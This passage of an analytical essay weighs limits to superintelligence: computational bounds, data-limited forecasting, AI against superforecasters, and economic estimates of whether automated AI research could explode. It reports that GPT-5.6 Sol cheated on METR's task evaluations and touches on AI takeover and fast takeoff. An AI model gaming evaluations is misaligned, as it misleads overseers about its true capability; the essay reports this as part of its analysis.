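Some problems that experts found just as hard lie close to a limit. One is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They credited AI with the main ideas. Researchers had sought such a method for decades, but Aaronson notes that a method that makes random choices had already achieved the same growth rate. The best earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor of at most about 4 on any network that could exist, and no method can avoid reading the whole network. The result was a major theoretical advance, but there was almost no room for a practical gain.

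Matrix multiplication matters more to AI, because it makes up most of the computation in neural networks. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered it to just under 2.3712 in August 2026, and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal.

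Experts had misjudged this limit too. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for matrix multiplication would be 2. He had expected a proof of any higher limit to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP. For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from n³ to n^2.25 reduces a trillion steps to a billion, if we ignore constant factors. In practice those factors are so large that the theoretically fastest methods would be slower than simple ones on any matrix developers use.

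The result limits one kind of self-improvement. An AI that looked for faster ways to multiply the matrices in its own network could not keep finding large speedups forever, however intelligent it became. The proof does not limit what it could gain by using a network that needs fewer multiplications, accepting less precise arithmetic, or running on chips that perform each multiplication more efficiently.

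## Forecasting: limits set by data and chance

Even a reasoner free of computational limits, such as those on matrix multiplication, could learn no more from its data than the data contain. François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that civilisation improves itself only linearly, proposed an upper limit for intelligence itself in March 2026. He wrote on social media that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum, and that people wrongly picture it as a quantity like height, which can always increase. He compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which achieves very little once the ball is nearly round.

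### Intelligence as efficiency

The claim depends on a definition from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, a child who reaches a respectable standard at chess in fifty games is more intelligent than a program that has played ten million, even if the program beats the child. Chollet did not present this definition as the only valid one.

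This kind of efficiency has an upper limit. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each example rules out at most half of the remaining ones. Nobody can be sure of identifying the rule from fewer than ten examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A learner could therefore improve a great deal if it needs a thousand examples, but hardly at all if it needs twelve. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, whose model of accelerating research appears above, described an ideal learner that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could carry out the whole procedure, but it defines the optimum precisely.

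Chollet thought that intelligent people were close to, but not quite at, the optimum. He accepted that machines would have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect recall, but said people could get most of these from external tools.

People do learn some things efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts players into unfamiliar computer games without telling them the rules or the goal, and counts how many actions they need. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. AI systems also did badly on earlier puzzles in the series, until models that reason before answering made rapid progress. The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. Chollet's claim is about how close people are to the optimum, and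 the scores can't show that because they only compare machines with people.

Chollet's remark about tools is the weaker part of the argument. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but its owner can still relate only about seven at a time, and so can't see patterns that involve hundreds of variables together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which takes account of interactions among all the parts of a protein at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool. But its users benefit only by accepting its answers, much as a chess player could beat anyone by copying an engine's moves. When the tool does the reasoning, we can infer little about what it can do from the limits of the human mind.

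Towell also points out that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Evolution fitted human minds to problems such as keeping track of a few companions, so people could be near the optimum at those problems and far from it in genetics. Chollet would therefore have to make his case field by field, though this doesn't show that people are far from the optimum in most fields.

### Two weeks of weather

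Weather forecasting is the clearest example of a limit set by data. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation from a printout that had rounded one of its numbers from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one for a while and then diverged completely. Scientists call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow like this.

Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If e is the error in the initial measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, the forecast lasts for:

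range = 2 days × log₂(E/e)

If E is 128 times e, the error reaches it after seven doublings, or 14 days. The table shows what better measurement would add.

| Error in the initial measurements | Useful range |
|---|---|
| Current level | 14 days |
| One half | 16 days |
| One tenth | 20.6 days |
| One hundredth | 27.3 days |
| One thousandth | 33.9 days |

Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend forecasts by less than three weeks. Returns diminish severely but have no ceiling, since every tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days.

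The real atmosphere is probably harder to forecast. Errors about small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors about large storms, and they spread to larger features. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. As an illustration, suppose that knowing the largest features gives five days of useful forecast, and that each halving of the smallest feature measured adds 63 per cent as many days as the step before. The steps add 5, 3.2, 2, 1.3 days and so on, and the total never reaches 14 days, however fine the measurements. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives about 15 days as the point where weather forecasts become random.

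AI has made weather forecasts somewhat more accurate and greatly reduced the computing needed to produce them. Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, which could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional model, put its own AI model into regular service in 2025. The Centre reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent more accurate and used about a thousandth of the energy. In the worked example, removing 20 per cent of the initial error would extend the forecast by only about 15 hours.

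The two-week limit may be too low. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. With those adjustments, GraphCast showed some skill more than 30 days ahead. Nobody could forecast this way, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments probably also made up for faults in GraphCast, since they helped a different AI model much less.

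Someone who only watches the sky can forecast the weather perhaps a day or two ahead, so the limit is well beyond unaided human ability. But it is only a few days beyond what conventional computer models had already achieved, so even a superintelligence could add little at this one task.

### Irreducible error in human affairs

Forecasts of wars and elections may have a limit similar to that of weather forecasts, though no comparable equation describes these events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They thought that few real tasks resemble chess, where human weaknesses left machines a lot of room to do better. In many other fields, they expected a high irreducible error, meaning prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the available data, and they thought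 people were already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score. They take the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the results over many questions. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p on the available evidence and a forecaster says q, then:

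expected score = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected squared error, or Brier score, is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is irreducible, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent expects 0.25. Most of the error here comes from chance, so a much better forecaster scores only slightly better.

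The irreducible error depends on the evidence, however. If a new poll raises the chance of an event from 70 to 90 per cent, the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to 0.09. An AI that reads thousands of local newspapers can use more data than a team of people could, so the team's limit need not apply to the AI.

We can't work out from scores alone how much error is irreducible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, the best human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.081. A perfect forecaster would score about the same if every question had a 91 per cent chance of going one way, but an imperfect forecaster could also get that score on questions that better research would have answered.

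Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* looks for indirect evidence by comparing forecasts with a baseline of always saying 50 per cent. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, beat this baseline by only 0.04 Brier points in sports. Professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site where many questions are about geopolitics, so skill counts for about three times as much there. Alexander concludes that we shouldn't expect miracles from better forecasters but can't rule out further gains of ordinary size.

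Human forecasting certainly had much room to improve. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that the best forecasters, whom researchers call superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If trained people are near the limit, selection and method got them there, since most people are far from it.

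### AI against expert forecasters

Comparisons between models and human forecasters have changed quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

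AI systems reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, it ranked above the median forecast of the whole group of superforecasters.

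The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute must estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

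Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 entrants on ForecastBench. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market prices they received. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that had clearly beaten the market. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median. This counts equally against claims of superhuman skill and against the superforecasters. We would expect this result if the error in market prices were already near the irreducible minimum, although a small advantage is also hard to detect in a limited number of questions.

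Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
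| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, was open to anyone, and in September an AI won it for the first time. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In 2025 the forecaster de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company.

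Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no AI has clearly outperformed trained teams. But we would also see parity if AI were passing through the human range on its way up, as chess engines did. If the bots stay level with the professionals over the next few years while the underlying models keep improving, that would be good evidence of a limit near human performance.

Most of these questions also resolve within months. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists harder kinds of questions, including what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy and what will happen decades from now. Tests in about 2025 found AI much worse at "what if" questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute now study "what if" questions using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can replay a game with one decision changed and see what difference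 it made.

Human and AI forecasters have both predicted AI progress poorly. A few months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026. Alexander says forecasters had underestimated AI's progress every year. One surprise could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a mistake that better reasoning could have corrected. In this field, at least, the experts do not seem to have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

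### Large effects without deeper reasoning

The economist Noah Smith took Chollet's claim seriously in July 2026 and thought people might already be close to the best possible performance at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data and exercising judgement. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any fairly clever person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith suspected that AI might never be much better than thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant. He also observed that daily life had barely changed, even though he considered AI already more intelligent than people. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because slow adoption could also explain it.

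Smith nevertheless expected AI to have very large effects, because it combines human-style reasoning with things computers have always done better than people. One of these is copying. More data centres can run more copies of an AI, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

Speed and memory could matter just as much. Smith described the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-printing machines, which are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Competitors cannot simply steal the method, because it consists of many small techniques spread among many employees, some of whom use them unknowingly. An AI with access to cameras and sensors throughout a factory could notice such techniques, suggest changes and learn from the results. It would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it would not need to be cleverer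 than an engineer.

Smith's most speculative idea was that AI might be able to use patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, which he called "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws behind human conversation and had little success, but language models learned to converse anyway. Smith thought that economies, turbulent air or the hot plasma in a fusion reactor might also follow cloud laws. Language is a favourable example, because people had already written trillions of words for models to learn from. Most of the other systems have no comparable record, and some of their behaviour may be chaotic.

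If Smith is right, Chollet's limit matters less than it seems, because an AI that far exceeded the best humans through speed, memory and numbers would still be a superintelligence. Smith's examples give less support to a fast takeoff, since a factory has to make and test real mirrors before anyone can learn from them.

### Learning without feedback

That delay is the basis of another objection, which applies even if intelligence has no optimum. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a company could automate all of its AI research and still not get superintelligence in other fields. AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their actual work online, but negotiators and generals have mostly left commentary about theirs. Reed compares learning from such commentary to training AlphaZero on chess books instead of games.

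Reed says that more efficient learning would not help where the relevant data do not exist. Simulation would not help either, because researchers who do not understand a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. An isolated AI would improve its test scores without improving its real ability. This has already happened on a small scale in programming, where human maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the code changes that automatic graders accepted on a widely used test. Reed adds that some information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them.

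Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument with two examples of learning by trial and error. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than twenty years because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse to let AI run experiments in social policy and medicine as fast as it could.

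An undated essay, *Limits to Learning*, extends the point to takeovers and other unprecedented projects. The engineers who reached the Moon had the budget to fail with many rockets first, and the essay expresses doubt that any mind could succeed at something comparably new without conspicuous failures. It also poses a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most scientists would probably take the papers, but producing them takes intelligence as well as data. A commenter similarly objected that intelligence affects how quickly people learn, so equal experience does not produce equal knowledge.

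The objection is strongest against a fast takeoff that happens entirely inside a data centre, and weaker against superintelligence in general, which Reed considers possible. AI companies can learn from how their systems perform in the businesses that buy them, and one system can learn from many workplaces at once, as in MIRI's hospital example. Those businesses may refuse to share their data, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect privacy rules to slow this learning further. But people also start unfamiliar jobs with little relevant data, and they become competent within months. An AI that learned new jobs as efficiently as people do would need far less feedback than Reed assumes. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Mathematics, programming and games provide some variety, but nobody knows whether skill at learning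 those would carry over to learning to run a business.

### Control, experiments and rivals

An agent often does not need a long-range forecast, because it can watch what happens and respond. In the weather example, an error that doubles every two days grows by a factor of about 33,000 in a month. A machine's deviation from its course could grow at the same rate, but a controller that measures the deviation once a day and corrects it as accurately as it can measure will keep it within about 1.4 times the measurement error. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level this way without predicting gusts. The method requires enough power to make the corrections, which nobody has over the weather, and it fails when a single mistake is irreversible.

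Choosing experiments well can also reduce the number needed. Suppose one of a million possible causes explains a fault. Testing them one at a time would take half a million tests on average, but if each test can rule out half of the remaining causes, 20 are enough. A more intelligent experimenter would find such tests more often. It could not make each test run faster, so if every test takes a month, 20 tests in sequence would still take over a year and a half.

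Gwern's point that small advantages matter when agents compete applies to forecasting too. Suppose a prediction market offers a contract for 50 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true probability is 52 per cent. A trader who knows this expects to earn 4 per cent on each purchase, before fees. By the formula above, the trader's expected Brier score is 0.0004 better than the market's, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect on a benchmark.

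Some AI forecasters seem to be making money. FutureSearch earned 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and a developer at a rival firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a founder who reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent. The field has many entrants, so luck and selection may explain part of these successes. The profits should also shrink as more traders use similar systems.

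AI could increase the amount of forecasting people do even if it never became more accurate than they are. A team of superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000 for a forecast, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, roughly a thousandth of the time and price. A government that now commissions ten forecasts a year could have one for every decision it makes.

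A ceiling on one task is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can achieve overall. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses as well as any superintelligence could, yet be far less capable at other tasks. Chollet, like Narayanan and Kapoor, needs the stronger premise that limits near the human level are common among the tasks that confer power. Geopolitical forecasting may confer power, but so do breaking codes and designing drugs. Being unable to predict the next election would do little to hold back an AI that was far better than people at both of these.

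## AI research: measured returns and bottlenecks

An intelligence explosion would require AI research to speed up, so measurements of that research bear on superintelligence directly, while aircraft, chips and chess engines are only analogies. Economists have estimated how quickly AI research gets harder and whether a fixed supply of computing power would hold it back. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers also published figures on how much of this research AI systems can do.

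### Estimating the returns to AI software

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by the computing power needed for a fixed result. If training a program to recognise images with a certain accuracy takes half as much computing as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. They then divide this progress by the growth in research effort, which they mostly measure by the number of researchers:

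r = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of research effort per year

This is the returns parameter from the standard research equation. Measuring it against a fixed result gives it a definite scale, which chess ratings lack, but leaves out new abilities. ChatGPT was much more useful than GPT-3.5, the model it was built on, and no measure of efficiency would show the difference.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the available estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all AI research and nobody added hardware. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion, and it would not have to wait for factories to make new chips.

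| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but the last of these figures come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson consider the figure for image recognition the most relevant, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so it could be above or below 1. The last figure is the roughest. It compares the efficiency of the typical algorithm, which rose 28 per cent a year, with the numbers of American programmers and computing graduates, which grew by about 7 per cent a year. Neither number is a good count of the people who improve algorithms.

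An r below 1 may matter little in practice, as chess shows. Chess engines overtook every human player even though their software probably had an r of about 0.8. The engines could not improve themselves, but they kept getting better because people kept working on them and computers became cheaper.

Eth and Davidson adjusted these estimates in both directions. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better instructions and tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities might double it again. These adjustments raised their best guess for current AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers with fixed hardware could run fewer experiments than they are used to. The adjustments are informed guesses large enough to determine the conclusion. Eth and Davidson concluded that a software explosion was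 "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way.

Eth and Davidson also estimated how fast such a process would be at first. The computers that train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps millions within a few years. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the computing required would then fall. They thought efficiency, which was doubling about every six months when they wrote, might soon double every month or two. The table starts from a doubling time of 30 days and assumes that researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

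| r | Successive doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 4.4 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 80 days |

At r = 0.7, progress slows from the start but still brings a 32-fold gain in the first ten months. Evidence that r is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion, but not large gains within a year. However, the gain is in the amount of research AI can do, and need not make any single system 32 times as capable.

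### Efficiency and capability

Eth and Davidson began their calculation with AI that can already do everything a researcher does. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli considered the earlier period, when AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. He showed that an explosion then requires fast enough improvement in both efficiency (the output per unit of computing on tasks AI can do) and capability (the share of tasks it can do).

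If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks get faster and cheaper, but everyone still waits for the people doing the remaining tasks, as chip designers at Intel wait for their engineers. The same computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

A formula from the paper gives the most that AI could multiply research output if AI labour were unlimited:

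maximum multiple = 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. In that case, when AI can do half the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, but this at most doubles research output.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum multiple if σ = 0 | Maximum multiple if σ = 0.61 |
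|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli used 0.61, borrowed from a model of AI and economic growth. The columns differ so much that the effect of automating half or even most of the work is hard to predict from that share alone.

#### Efficiency: 1.07

An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double efficiency. Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. He compared them with staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The last column also counts computing for experiments as research effort. He treated this as an upper estimate of how fast effort has grown.

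| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to answer graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Only gains that do not depend on a model's size | 1.1-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |
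| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |

His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. If efficiency doubled in the first month and no effort were duplicated, a thousandfold gain would take about three months at the top of that range, eight months at the central estimate and 300 years at the bottom.

The estimate of r also depends on which researchers are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate would put r above 4. If leading companies mostly make their own discoveries, their staff numbers are the better measure, but if they mostly adopt ideas from published research, the wider field produced much of the efficiency gains. The growth rates also cover different years, as Tadepalli acknowledges.

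#### Capability: 3.45

Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes over research tasks using METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing in a software explosion. He then used the tasks in METR's test to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

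The resulting capability estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, meaning that each doubling of research effort brings 3.45 doublings of the maximum in the formula above. Growth in capability therefore looks more than sufficient, but the data are limited. Although a research project can last months, only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours.

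METR's measure has also become harder to use. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. Counting the cheating as failure gave a task length of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. The two figures are over four doublings apart, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR considered neither figure reliable.

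#### An explosion in 49 per cent of simulations

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn from the ranges that published evidence supports. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Capability alone was sufficient in another 37 per cent, efficiency alone was sufficient in 7 per cent, and neither was sufficient in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves too much out.

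The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten, as the table of efficiency measures shows.

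### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing power?

Tadepalli counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not what their experiments would need. He calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. With a fixed supply of chips, a million AI researchers could lack the computing power to test most of their ideas.

Past progress is a poor guide to what developers could achieve with fixed hardware, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period that economists have studied. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale may have opened up new easy discoveries, since nobody had yet tried to design algorithms for models of that size. The fourth row of the efficiency table, which comes from a study that Tadepalli cites, supports this suggestion. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all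 but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose value depends on scale. Developers with fixed hardware would still benefit from methods that work best at today's large scale, but they could not count on further growth to make those methods more valuable.

Eth and Davidson also describe ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from small ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it once the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need few large experiments.

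#### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. Their method relies on the way companies respond to prices:

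ln(computing per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant

This σ describes substitution between researchers and computing, whereas Tadepalli's describes substitution between research tasks. If wages double relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using four times as much computing per employee, σ is 2. If σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, and an explosion with fixed hardware is possible if r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

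Their first version of the calculation counts all research computing equally. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The table gives the main result for each version and some of their checks.

| Data used | σ, counting all research computing | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
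| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different estimate of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first version suggests that researchers can readily make up for scarce computing, and the second that they cannot at all. The second version's main estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as broadly consistent with the main results. The last check deserves more attention, because its estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and would reverse the first version's conclusion.

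The two versions give different results because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But when measured by the cost of an experiment on a near-frontier model, computing became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for it.

Both versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis lack good data. They knew the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, which a news report put at one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they accept that its result could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

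#### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

The second version contains a reply to Eth and Davidson's claim that more efficient software lets a fixed supply of chips run more experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten experiments, each a tenth of the size of its main training run, and a new method doubles efficiency. It could run twenty experiments of the old kind. But if it also uses the method to build a better main model, experiments a tenth of the size of the new training run need as much hardware as the old ones did, so it can still run only ten. The number would grow only if researchers became better at learning from small experiments.

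The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. The size-dependent gains described above suggest that small experiments would miss some important improvements. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 suggest that small experiments can reveal a lot, although it is easier to forecast how a known method will scale than to discover which new method will scale best.

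Even if research effort has a ceiling, that ceiling could be high. If labour and computing start out equally important in Whitfill and Wu's equation, unlimited AI labour with fixed computing could raise research effort by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Effort could not rise at all if σ were 0, but it could double at 0.5, rise 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. A σ just below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but allows a very large, temporary increase in the pace of research.

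Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce but not the only thing that matters. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips assigned to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, since work on other models absorbed about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

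An OpenAI survey of its own researchers points the other way. It asked what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If extra labour were useless without extra computing, researchers should not trade away any computing to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with a σ of zero.

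### What AI agents could do in 2026

The models described so far estimate the effect of automation from past trends. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives direct figures for the research tasks that OpenAI staff hand to agents.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours, March | 23% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours, October | 46% |
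| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours, March | 13% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success on both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, or begun to give them harder ones, so the trend could overstate or understate the models' improvement.

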